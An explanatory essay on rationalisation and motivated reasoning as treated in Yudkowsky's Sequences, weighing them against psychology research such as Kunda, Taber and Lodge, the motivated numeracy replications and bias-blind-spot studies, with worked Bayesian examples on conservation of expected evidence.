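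Outside the puzzle, people rarely know how many signs there were. They can also misuse the idea, and Yudkowsky warns them not to dismiss an unwelcome argument just because the person making it is biased. Somebody who dislikes an argument usually knows the case for her own side already, so hearing the other side gives her no reason to think there are more unseen signs in her side's favour. The blue stamp on box B therefore still counts as evidence. In a comment under *The Bottom Line*, he says his main point was about the evidence people should draw from their own conclusions, and was not a way to devalue other people's arguments.

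### Stopping when the answer pleases

People who gather their own evidence can mislead themselves even if they count everything they find. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivating Continuation*, Yudkowsky points out that someone buying a house has no fixed list to choose from and looks at one house after another until she decides she has seen enough. If she has a hidden reason to want the current favourite, she has a motive to stop while it is ahead, or to keep looking if the evidence leans towards an answer she dislikes.

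The example of the boxes shows how much harm stopping early can do. Suppose a man who hopes for box B looks at the ten signs one at a time, stops as soon as B is ahead, and chooses A only if B is never ahead. He reads each sign correctly, and when he stops, the signs he has seen do justify giving B a 60 per cent chance. But if the diamond is in box A, he will still choose B about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for someone who looked at all ten signs.

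Yudkowsky's example of the opposite habit is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking caused lung cancer. Fisher suggested that some people might have a gene that made them both want to smoke and develop cancer. He smoked and consulted for tobacco firms. Yudkowsky says only that "maybe" this gave him a hidden motive, and the example doesn't prove more than that, since a statistician with no ties to the industry could have raised the same possibility.

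A reader can check how much time and money the next piece of evidence would take. Yudkowsky suspects motivated stopping when somebody has reached a comfortable conclusion without doing quick, easy checks, such as looking at a website or spending five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. He suspects motivated continuation when somebody faced with an uncomfortable conclusion decides to wait for evidence that is expensive and years away. He doesn't mind another hour of discussion, but he objects when people wait ten years for another $20 million study and ignore the evidence they already have, when they could act on it now and change their minds later.

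Yudkowsky took the idea from a distinction by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people like a conclusion, they ask "can I believe this?", and when they dislike one, they ask "must I believe this?" Most evidence allows many conclusions but compels few. If there is a 31 per cent chance that box B holds the diamond, its owner can go on believing in box B because 31 per cent leaves it possible, and reject box A because 69 per cent leaves room for doubt. He could reason the same way if the chance were 10 per cent. He might notice the double standard if he asked how strong the same evidence would seem if it pointed the other way.

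### Reasons that came afterwards

In other cases there was no search. In *Fake Justification*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who has bought a gem-studded laptop for $1 million and defends the purchase by saying the money will create jobs and eventually help more people afford laptops. For the same price he could have given 5,000 cheap laptops to people who had none, which would also have created jobs. He actually bought it because he thought "Ooh, shiny", and no later argument can change that.

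Readers can spot a fake justification by looking for an unlikely coincidence. The friend may admit that he bought the laptop on impulse but say that, on reflection, it was the best way to help people who have no laptop. It would be odd if an impulse purchase also turned out to be the best option by an unrelated standard. As Yudkowsky puts it, "It's improbable that you used mistaken reasoning, yet made no mistakes." A later check can justify the decision only if it could have overturned it, and he compares most dutiful self-criticism to free elections in a one-party country.

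Yudkowsky also accuses former believers who still revere the Bible, now for its literary quality, of the same thing. This example is less convincing, because people often grow fond of a book for bad reasons and later find good ones. He accepts that the Bible's fame is a fair reason to consider it, but objects that these readers never compared it neutrally with other books. That may well be true of most of them, but it is also true of most people's favourite books.

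In December 2008, Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* discussed the reasons people give for rejecting an idea. He writes that some people dismiss his views on superintelligent AI on the grounds that he has no PhD. He doubts that this is their real reason, since the same people do not raise it when he writes about human rationality. He thinks the idea immediately strikes them as science fiction or a cult, and that they look for a reason only when somebody asks for one. He expects they would find another objection if he got a doctorate. He cites Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, who heard similar complaints and then spent six years working out the technical details and earning a PhD. Yudkowsky never heard that any of the critics changed their minds.

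People can test their own objection by imagining it removed and asking whether they would then agree. This is good practice, but a reason can be real without being decisive. Suppose a listener gives a strange claim odds of 1 to 1,000 and would triple them if the speaker had a doctorate. He would still reject the claim at 3 to 1,000, although the missing doctorate was one of his reasons. People with unpopular ideas can also use the theory to avoid answering objections. But Yudkowsky advises people to question their own rejections first, and says that publicly psychoanalysing an opponent makes a conversation degenerate very fast.

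### What psychologists found

Yudkowsky's examples are mostly thought experiments and anecdotes, but psychologists had studied rationalisation for decades. The most influential review is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton. Kunda separated the wish to be accurate from "directional goals", or wishes to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that a directional goal affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People then feel objective, because each thing they remember is true and they don't notice what they have failed to remember.

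In one of her own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Consumption made no such difference among men, whom the article didn't threaten. Men and women presumably held much the same opinions about caffeine, so the women's doubts seem to have come from the threat.

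Kunda also found limits to this. Yudkowsky's clever arguer cannot change his conclusion once he has written it, whereas Kunda argues that people believe what they want only if they can construct a case that would satisfy a neutral observer. In one experiment, researchers led some people to think that introversion was good for them and others that extraversion was. Each group shifted its self-description in the flattering direction, but extraverts still described themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did. In another study, participants read research on caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to resist its conclusion rated the methods as weaker than other participants did, but they still rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker parts.

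The review also reports that telling participants they would have to justify their judgments to others reduced several biases, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards had no effect, perhaps because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly. The review also describes experimental support for the check of imagining that the evidence pointed the other way. People judging research on the death penalty were harsher on studies that went against their views, and telling them to be objective did not help. The difference disappeared when researchers asked them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite.

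Kunda suggests that this works because a wish may only lead people to ask a slanted question, such as "Am I extraverted?", which they then answer by their ordinary habit of looking for examples that fit. In a study she cites, participants who judged whether a woman suited a job for an extravert recalled more of her extraverted behaviour than those who judged her for an introvert's job, though they had no stake in the answer. If she is right, rationalisation does not always need a strong desire, and someone who feels neutral should still try the opposite question.

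Psychologists have not agreed on how to tell motivated reasoning from other causes of the same behaviour. Someone who has read ten sound studies that agree is right to look harder at an eleventh that contradicts them, but an observer who doesn't know about the ten might think she was protecting her opinion. Kunda acknowledged that many experiments had this problem. For example, smokers who doubted a report on smoking may already have thought smoking fairly safe. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to distinguish motivated reasoning as one of three basic questions that are still open, along with what triggers it and which mental processes produce it. The effect is well supported, but nobody can reliably diagnose it from one person's single judgment.

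### When it is sound to begin with the conclusion

In *Against the Bottom Line*, the LessWrong user gRR objected that nobody can think in the order Yudkowsky recommends. In gRR's experience, people reach a conclusion by intuition, look for a chain of reasoning that supports it, then check the chain and drop or repair the defective parts. gRR argued that reasoning needs a conclusion to aim at. On this view, the danger is that people may stop checking too soon or repair only the arguments for the side they like.

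Mathematicians often choose a theorem first and then look for a proof, and as a commenter pointed out, a proof is no less correct because somebody set out to find it. Whether such a search is sound depends on what would have happened if the conclusion had been false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a careful search would turn up a good argument 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding one raises the probability to 89 per cent, and failing to find one lowers it to 18 per cent. Now suppose a less demanding searcher would find an acceptable argument 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding one then raises the probability only to 51 per cent, however good the argument feels.

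A false theorem in mathematics has no proof, so finding a proof settles the matter, and a long failure to find one is a reason for doubt. On most other subjects, a determined person can nearly always find some argument for a claim, even a false one. The searcher also has to count the arguments that failed, because he becomes the clever arguer if he tries five, rejects four and remembers only the fifth.

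Most of the replies to gRR said that a conclusion one is still prepared to drop is not a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense. One commenter described choosing one side of a hard decision more or less at random and defending it for hours against imaginary friends and relatives. This was exhausting, so the commenter switched to the other side, which was easier to defend. The bottom line in this case was the side the commenter finally settled on. Yudkowsky had already made this point in *Fake Justification*, writing that a criticism that could overturn a conclusion becomes part of what produced that conclusion. He added that people greatly overestimate how likely they are to change their minds.

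So gRR's method is sound for people whose checks really do throw out conclusions they like, and useless for people whose checks never do. Readers can look at their own record. Someone who often starts from a hunch and cannot remember when a search for reasons last ended in giving one up has probably been rationalising. (The more deliberate techniques for doubting a cherished belief come later in the Sequences.)

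### Arguing in groups

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber go further than gRR in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments in conversation, and that people look for arguments on their own side because that is how they persuade others. On their theory, this habit looks like a defect in a person thinking alone but lets a group divide the work efficiently, with each member making the best case for one answer and the others testing it.

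Their best evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. About 10 per cent of people get this right alone, but about 80 per cent did when they worked in groups. The gain can't come entirely from one member solving the puzzle and telling the others, because at a 10 per cent success rate only about 41 per cent of groups of five would include someone who could solve it alone. Transcripts also show that most members gave up their first answer only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong.

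Wanting a claim to be false can help people test it. In another version, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people, and participants who belonged to the group and disliked the stereotype had a motive to refute it. More than half of them chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the other participants. They were asking "must I believe this?", which was the right question for this task.

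Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He notes that courts rely on the idea that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. With two clever arguers in the box problem, one for each owner, the listener does almost as well as with a curious inquirer. In the ten-sign example, the listener would hear about all ten signs and arrive at 31 per cent. But he adds that real problems often have more than two sides, and often have answers that neither side is looking for.

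Mercier and Sperber's theory also requires that the group's members disagree to begin with and share an interest in the truth. If everyone in the room wants box B, they will repeat the four signs to each other and become more confident. Mercier and Sperber say that like-minded groups tend to move towards more extreme opinions. Wason's puzzle is a favourable case, because one person can demonstrate the right answer to another, which is not possible for a question such as whether a marriage will last.

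The theory also depends on people judging other people's arguments more fairly than they produce their own. Yet Mercier and Sperber review experiments in which people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and used the time to find flaws. In politics, knowledgeable people did this especially well. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were producing counterarguments and not really evaluating. That may be so, but it suggests that the fairest judges are people who have not yet formed an opinion, and on important subjects there may be few such listeners.

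They doubt that people can be taught to overcome the bias on their own, and say that courses in critical thinking have not had very good results. This is a problem for a collection of essays that people mostly read alone. The comments under the essays give readers some opponents, as they did for gRR. The post argued for one side, other users explained the distinction between a guess and a bottom line, and gRR accepted it, writing "feeling stupid now". But gRR was arguing against Yudkowsky on a site that had grown out of his essays, and a reader who defended him there would probably have met less resistance.

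## Whether knowing about biases makes people reason worse

Anyone who learns how rationalisation works also gains a new way to dismiss people who disagree with her. Yudkowsky described this danger early, in an April 2007 essay called *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99 per cent confident, they are right only about 70 per cent of the time. Remembering whom he was talking to, he hastily added that she had to apply this scepticism evenly, including to herself, and not just to things she disagreed with. She replied, "Are you kidding? This is great!" and said she was going to use it all the time.

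### Ammunition

Yudkowsky's second example is a man who had learned the same fact about experts. The man said that because experts were wrong so often, he preferred to assume that things would go on as they had in the past, and he built a long and shaky forecast on that assumption. The experts' errors don't justify this. If claims they make with 99 per cent confidence come true 70 per cent of the time, a listener should be 70 per cent confident in them, which still makes each claim more than twice as likely to be true as false. The man instead ignored the experts and relied on his own forecasting, without checking how often it was right.

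Yudkowsky then told him about disconfirmation bias, the habit of attacking unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, and said that skilled arguers are especially prone to it. The next time Yudkowsky said something he didn't like, the man shook his head, sighed, and accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that people can raise against any claim, true or false.

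The objection that somebody is a skilful arguer should leave a listener's confidence in their claim roughly where it was. Clever people argue skilfully whether they are right or wrong, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An objection should lower confidence only if it is harder to make against a true claim than against a false one, as when a critic can point to a step that doesn't follow.

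Knowledge of biases may be more dangerous than other knowledge because everybody has biases, so a person can dismiss anyone as biased without knowing the subject. An investor who badly wants his shares to rise can explain away bad news by calling the analyst biased. He could also use economics, but he would have to find an economic fact that fits, and other people could check it. This makes Yudkowsky's worry plausible, but it doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

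He changed his teaching because of it. In a later talk, he introduced the subject with the conjunction fallacy, then spent thirty minutes on motivated reasoning from as many angles as he could, because he thought the audience would probably never hear the warnings otherwise. To avoid doing harm, he makes it a rule never to mention overconfidence or calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often one is right) until he has covered motivated reasoning and how it affects clever people.

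The 2015 book does not follow this rule. It puts *Planning Fallacy*, which describes students who missed completion dates they were 99 per cent sure of meeting, in the first volume, and the essay about how knowing about biases can do harm in the second. But readers get a shorter warning first, in Bensinger's introduction.

Yudkowsky's essay combines three claims that need different evidence: that knowing about biases may not make people reason better, that it may make them reason worse, and that it may do the most damage to clever people, because they are the best at arguing. He is most confident about the third. He writes that having too much ready ammunition for arguments is one of the main ways clever people end up stupid, in the sense of "dysrationalia", the psychologist Keith Stanovich's word for irrational thinking in people of good intelligence. His evidence is one political science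 paper and people he has met.

### The study behind the warning

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested six predictions. They predicted that people would rate arguments for their own side as stronger (the prior attitude effect), spend more time and effort attacking arguments against it (disconfirmation bias), and pick sources from their own side when free to choose (confirmation bias). People would therefore hold more extreme opinions after reading a balanced set of arguments (attitude polarisation). These effects would be stronger in people with strong opinions (the attitude strength effect) and in people who knew a lot about politics, because they have more facts to argue with (the sophistication effect).

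The participants were students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in the first experiment and 136 in the second. They first gave their opinions on either affirmative action or gun control. Then they chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read on a computer board, where each button was labelled with the argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party. Next, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side of the other issue. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside, and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. A seventeen-question quiz measured their political knowledge, for example by asking what proportion of Congress it takes to override a veto.

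The instructions to be fair did not work well. Taber and Lodge measured how far the balance of people's ratings shifted between a policy's firmest opponents and its firmest supporters. A value of 0 would mean that opinions made no difference, and 1 that they moved the balance across the whole scale. The four results, one for each issue in each experiment, ranged from 0.33 to 0.47.

Among the best-informed third of students, the bias value for affirmative action was 0.67 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second. Among the least informed third it was −0.23 and 0.26, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. This sophistication effect was large for affirmative action but much weaker for gun control. On gun control, the least informed were slightly more biased than the best informed in the first experiment (0.69 against 0.63). In the second, the best informed were more biased (0.48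 against 0.10), but the difference was only marginally significant. Each group had 17 to 24 people, so the individual figures are rough.

Other results in the study were more consistent. When choosing what to read, well-informed students took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups that agreed with them, a larger share than less informed students took on both issues in both experiments. The well-informed and the strongly opinionated also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments against their side. In the second experiment, nearly all the thoughts students wrote down about an unwelcome argument were criticisms of it. After students rated the arguments about affirmative action, the opinions of the best-informed third were about 27 per cent more extreme than before.

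Yudkowsky describes the paper as confirming all six predictions, which is a little generous given the gun control results. A more serious problem is that the quiz measured knowledge of politics, not knowledge of biases, and nobody in either experiment learned anything about how people reason. Taber and Lodge also call their design a quasi-experiment because they measured political knowledge instead of assigning it. Well-informed students may differ from the others in ways that the quiz did not measure.

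The less informed students showed less bias, but their opinions were as extreme as anyone else's. Taber and Lodge think these students were less biased because they had neither the motive nor the means to defend their opinions, and say that such objectivity would do a democracy little good.

### Numeracy and the gun control table

A better-known experiment seemed to show the same pattern with reasoning skill instead of knowledge. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers from a made-up study and asked what it showed. For some, the study tested a skin cream, and for others, a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings in some versions, so the correct answer was either that the cream or ban worked or that it made things worse.

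Researchers chose numbers that mislead people who read the table quickly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. At a glance, gun control seems to have failed, because crime rose in most of the cities that had it, and in more cities with it than without it. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of the cities without it, so the cities with gun control did better.

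Over the whole experiment, 59 per cent of people got the wrong answer. When the question was about the skin cream, people with higher numeracy, meaning skill and care in reasoning with numbers, did better, and about 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth were right. When it was about the gun ban, Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the correct answer suited their party than if it suited the other party. For people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy.

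Kahan and colleagues think the result depends on when people stop thinking. If a quick reading of the table pleased highly numerate people, they accepted it and got the answer wrong, like everyone else. If it displeased them, they did the harder calculation and found that the table supported their side after all. Yudkowsky calls this motivated stopping, and the experiment illustrates it much better than his anecdote about Fisher. Kahan and colleagues don't regard the behaviour as stupid, because one citizen's opinion on gun control has no effect on crime, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with all of them.

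Even taken at face value, the experiment does not show that numeracy makes people reason worse. When the correct answer was unwelcome, highly numerate people did 3 points better than others among conservatives and 11 points better among liberals, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. When it was welcome, they did 21 to 32 points better. The parties were further apart among highly numerate people because numeracy clearly helped only when the correct answer was welcome. The estimate of how much further apart was imprecise, at 20 points plus or minus 16.

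Since then, most attempts to repeat the result have failed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read the numbers in a politically motivated way, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. A guest post on Kahan's site, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), discussed whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that such failures might come from small convenience samples that don't represent the public.

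Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) later tested the effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, with a sample large enough to detect it reliably. They fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting any data, and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the gap between political camps. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophy paper, classifies this as a failed replication, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, call the results mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team, in Australia, that had reproduced the effect, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results.

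Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a test meant to meet Kahan's objection. They used a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was good enough, and recruited 2,355 people, more than twice the original sample. Each person read a table about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People showed partisan bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the subject of the original study, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them and the more numerate half only 2 points. This was the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

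Two other studies provide less evidence than they seem to. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that numeracy made partisan bias worse. But the 1,114 Democrats and Republicans in its main comparison read the tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns in much the same way, so there was little partisan bias for numeracy to worsen. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people favoured their own side, and numerate people were better at distinguishing the results of two made-up studies, but the evidence on whether numeracy also made them more partisan was inconclusive.

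The claim that skill with numbers makes people more biased has therefore mostly failed to replicate. The replications do not settle whether political knowledge made Taber and Lodge's students more biased, because political knowledge differs from numeracy. A person can know every argument against gun control and still misread a table. But the evidence is too weak to cite the sophistication effect as a general law that clever people deceive themselves more, and Yudkowsky's essay comes close to doing that.

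### Disagreement without wishful thinking

Some of the behaviour in these experiments might not be motivated reasoning. People who have no stake in an answer can still interpret the same evidence differently if they trust different sources or start from different beliefs.

Trust is the simpler case. Suppose two people start at even odds on whether gun bans reduce crime, and each reads four arguments from either side. One of them trusts the groups that favour bans. She gives each of their arguments a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each opposing argument only 1.1. Her odds become

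odds = 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.1⁴ ≈ 3.5

which is a probability of about 78 per cent. The other trusts the opponents of bans to the same degree and ends at 22 per cent. They read the same eight arguments, and each updated correctly given whom she trusted, but an experimenter would record this as attitude polarisation. Druckman and McGrath (2018) make a similar point about climate change. Democrats and Republicans may disagree because they differ about which information is credible, and not because one party rejects evidence it dislikes.

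Earlier beliefs can also produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found, even in people who want only the correct answer. A woman who is nearly sure that gun control works might bet 9 to 1 that any study of it would find that it does. She glances at the table of cities, and her first impression is that gun control failed. If she gives that impression a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds are still 9 to 2 that the study favoured gun control. She has good reason to suspect that she misread the table, so she looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds the right answer. A man with the opposite opinion and the same first impression goes from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1 that the study went against gun control, so he sees no need to check.

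Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking about people's factual beliefs as well as their politics. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior beliefs, controlling for politics, and about 8 points more likely when it matched their politics, controlling for prior beliefs. Prior beliefs therefore explain only part of the bias. Kunda's caffeine study largely avoided the problem by comparing women with men.

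Taber and Lodge accept much of this. They grant that people have often thought hard about their opinions, and that some suspicion is sensible because political arguments tend to come from opponents with something to gain. They still find it hard to defend people whose opinions move further apart after reading the same arguments, and they doubt that experiments alone can show where sensible scepticism ends and bias begins. The example about trust suggests that moving apart can be defensible. But the woman may trust the groups that favour bans because they agree with her, and then bias still shapes her opinion through her choice of whom to trust.

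### The bias blind spot

Yudkowsky's mother saw at once how the fact about experts applied to other people. Psychologists call the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first studied it in 2002. They gave people short descriptions of biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures, and asked how prone they themselves and other people were to each. In different studies, the other people were the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. People rated themselves as less biased than the others, and a preregistered replication in 2021 found the same.

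In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich extended this to biases of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky studied, such as ignoring how common something is. People thought they were less prone than others to every one of these biases. The researchers also took four measures related to thinking ability and style, including self-reported scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. People who scored higher on each measure tended to have a larger blind spot.

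*The New Yorker* reported this under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter on LessWrong, under the heading *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out that this got the paper wrong. West and colleagues had written that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability, with the blind spot as an exception. In their title they claimed only that cognitive sophistication "does not attenuate" the blind spot.

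Later work makes even the exception look small. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues published a questionnaire about fourteen biases, most of them social. People's blind spots on it were unrelated to their reported verbal SAT scores and shrank slightly as their reported maths scores rose. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested the reasoning of 1,057 people in two experiments instead of relying on reported scores. People with higher ability again had larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in blind spots between people.

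About half of all people are less biased than the typical person, so someone who rates herself as less biased than average may be right. Clever people have a larger blind spot, meaning they rate themselves as less biased than others by a wider margin, but those ratings may be partly accurate if clever people really are less biased. To check this, Mandel and colleagues' second experiment both asked people about six biases and tested them for each one. People of higher ability did show less anchoring, less outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and less belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true). They did no better on the conjunction fallacy or the two social biases. But people who claimed to be less prone to a given bias than others were generally no less prone to it, with one exception among the six. People may have been right to think well of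 their reasoning overall, but they generally couldn't tell which errors they avoided.

Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the usual method exaggerates the effect. Researchers tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. Participants may reasonably repeat what they were told, but nobody has told them anything about themselves. In the first experiment, 74 per cent rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while 50 per cent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, as one would expect if the description influenced them less.

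### Whether teaching people about biases harms them

There is fairly good evidence that knowledge doesn't help with the blind spot, because everyone in these experiments had just read a description of the bias in question. At the end of their first experiment, Mandel and colleagues also told participants that 70 to 80 per cent of people rate themselves better than average, and then asked how they would rate on the most objective measures. Fifty-eight per cent said their rating would be the same, and the rest split almost evenly between better and worse. On average, then, people stood by their ratings, although they had rated themselves as less biased than the average respondent, which can't be true of the respondents as a group.

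Teaching sometimes helps, according to Bensinger's evidence on accounting courses and Kunda's on imagining the opposite result. Practicing a specific procedure may help where a description of a bias doesn't. The scores of the Sequences' own readers on bias tests are also relevant.

There is much less evidence that knowledge does harm. In *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) report two large studies in which people who strongly believed that biases exist perceived an especially large gap between how biased others were and how biased they were themselves. That fits Yudkowsky's worry, but the belief may not have caused the gap, and someone can be convinced that everyone is biased without having read any research.

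*Biases in ecological research*, a survey of scientists, reports that they thought their own studies much less at risk of bias than other people's. Knowledge about biases differed considerably between richer and poorer countries, but this gap was about the same size in both, so knowing more seems neither to have widened nor narrowed it. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Experience may have made senior scientists complacent, or they may really have learned to run better studies.

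None of these studies tests Yudkowsky's claim directly. To test it, researchers could teach a list of biases to a random half of a group, give everyone a task like Taber and Lodge's, and see whether the taught half became more one-sided. A third group could learn about motivated reasoning first, to test his rule for teaching. For now, the only support for the claim that knowing about biases makes people reason worse is a plausible mechanism and a few people Yudkowsky has met. That is a good reason for teachers to take care, but it doesn't show that readers of a book on bias usually reason worse afterward.

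His rule also has a weakness that he partly admits. The man who accused him of sophisticated arguing got the idea from a warning about motivated reasoning, which is what the rule tells teachers to start with. Yudkowsky says that even this notion "can be deadly" if it comes to mind too readily. (The man had learned about overconfident experts first, so he was not a fair test of the rule.)

Wang and Jeon offer a different remedy. In their third study, people predicted their own thoughts and behaviour at the same time as other people's, and the gap between the two sets of predictions disappeared. Yudkowsky asked something similar of his mother, but only after he had told her about the bias. The remedy may not work for every kind of question. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, people rated themselves on each bias and then immediately rated the average respondent, and they still thought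 themselves less biased on all fourteen.

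## Changing a belief in proportion to the evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how much each piece of evidence should change a belief, so a person can use it to tell whether her opinion has moved too far or not far enough. Reading a description of a bias does not give her a way to do this. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote several short essays on what follows from the rule. Together they contain one formula, and most of their advice is about noticing when a belief moves only in the direction one likes.

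### What it means when nothing happens

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their judges reasoned. They treated a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. Once she was in prison, they took both fear and calm as signs of guilt. Yudkowsky opens *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with this account and points out that someone who watched a single trial would have heard only half of the argument. Spee heard both halves because he met so many of the accused.

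The judges were breaking a law of probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The rule Yudkowsky applied to an evening's reading is that one's confidence in a claim today should equal the average of the confidence levels one might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. So if observing some piece of evidence would raise that confidence, not observing it must lower it.

Suppose a woman is 70 per cent confident that a colleague is looking for another job. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will take Friday off if he is looking, and a 40 per cent chance if he isn't. Her overall probability that he takes Friday off is

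0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

If he does, her confidence should rise to 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or about 82 per cent. If he comes to work, it should fall to 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 44 per cent. The average is

0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.44 ≈ 0.70

which is where she began. The possible fall is about twice as large as the possible rise because she thought the day off was about twice as likely as not. People who are already confident in a theory can gain only a little when its predictions come true, and should lose a lot when one fails.

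Statisticians knew the rule long before Yudkowsky named it. According to LessWrong's page on the rule, it is usually called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's contribution was to use it to check everyday arguments. His main example is from the Second World War, when American officials feared that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were hiding a "fifth column" of enemy agents. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee in 1942 that the lack of sabotage so far was itself ominous, because the agents were probably waiting to strike all at once. The government went on to intern about 120,000 people.

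Even if Warren was right about how such agents would behave, the absence of sabotage was very weak evidence that they existed. If they were certain to hold back, the chance of seeing no sabotage was 100 per cent with them present and perhaps 99 per cent without them. That likelihood ratio of 100 to 99 would raise a suspicion of 10 per cent to only 10.1 per cent. On the same assumption, an act of sabotage would have shown that there was no such group, which hardly anybody would have concluded. Yudkowsky's point is that people who count the absence of sabotage as evidence of a plot have to count sabotage as evidence against one.

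He concludes that it is "impossible to seek evidence that confirms a theory". People can only test a theory, since no honest plan for gathering evidence can be expected, on average, to leave them more confident. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith infers from this that nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their confidence in something will later double. Someone who is 10 per cent confident now, and sees a 60 per cent chance of being 20 per cent confident later, has an expected future confidence of at least 12 per cent, so she should not be at 10 per cent now.

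The rule is easy to misapply. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, admits in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that he used a wrong version of it for some time and drew other wrong conclusions from it. One natural mistake is to think that people can never predict which way their confidence will move. Suppose a man at a bus stop is 95 per cent sure that a bus will come in the next ten minutes, with each minute equally likely, and otherwise expects none. There is a 90.5 per cent chance that the first minute will pass without a bus, which would lower his confidence to about 94.5 per cent. So he can be fairly sure that he will soon be slightly less confident. The rule still holds because the 9.5 per cent chance that the bus comes and he becomes certain balances the likely small drop.

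What the rule forbids is expecting a change on average and not making it now. Fifteen years after the essay, Yudkowsky described learning about a subject and realising that he should have foreseen that almost any fact would move him the same way. The LessWrong post *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* records that this at first smelled like a violation of his own law. But he was describing an error he had noticed in himself, namely that he hadn't moved before he read the facts. Another post, *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, turns this into advice. People who can foresee where their own reasoning will take them should adopt the conclusion at once. (This applies only to changes that come from evidence and reasoning. Somebody who expects to have forgotten a password by next week has no reason to doubt it today.)

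### Moving down a little

People often resist lowering their confidence because they think a true theory can have no evidence against it. *Update Yourself Incrementally* uses the example of a coin that supposedly lands heads 95 per cent of the time. Even if the theory is true, about one flip in twenty will come up tails. A tail is ten times as likely if the coin is fair, so it cuts the odds of the 95 per cent theory against the fair-coin theory to a tenth of what they were. Each head nearly doubles those odds, and four heads more than make up for one tail. Someone who explains the tail away therefore gains nothing if the theory is true, since later heads will soon restore the odds, and ignores a warning if it is false.

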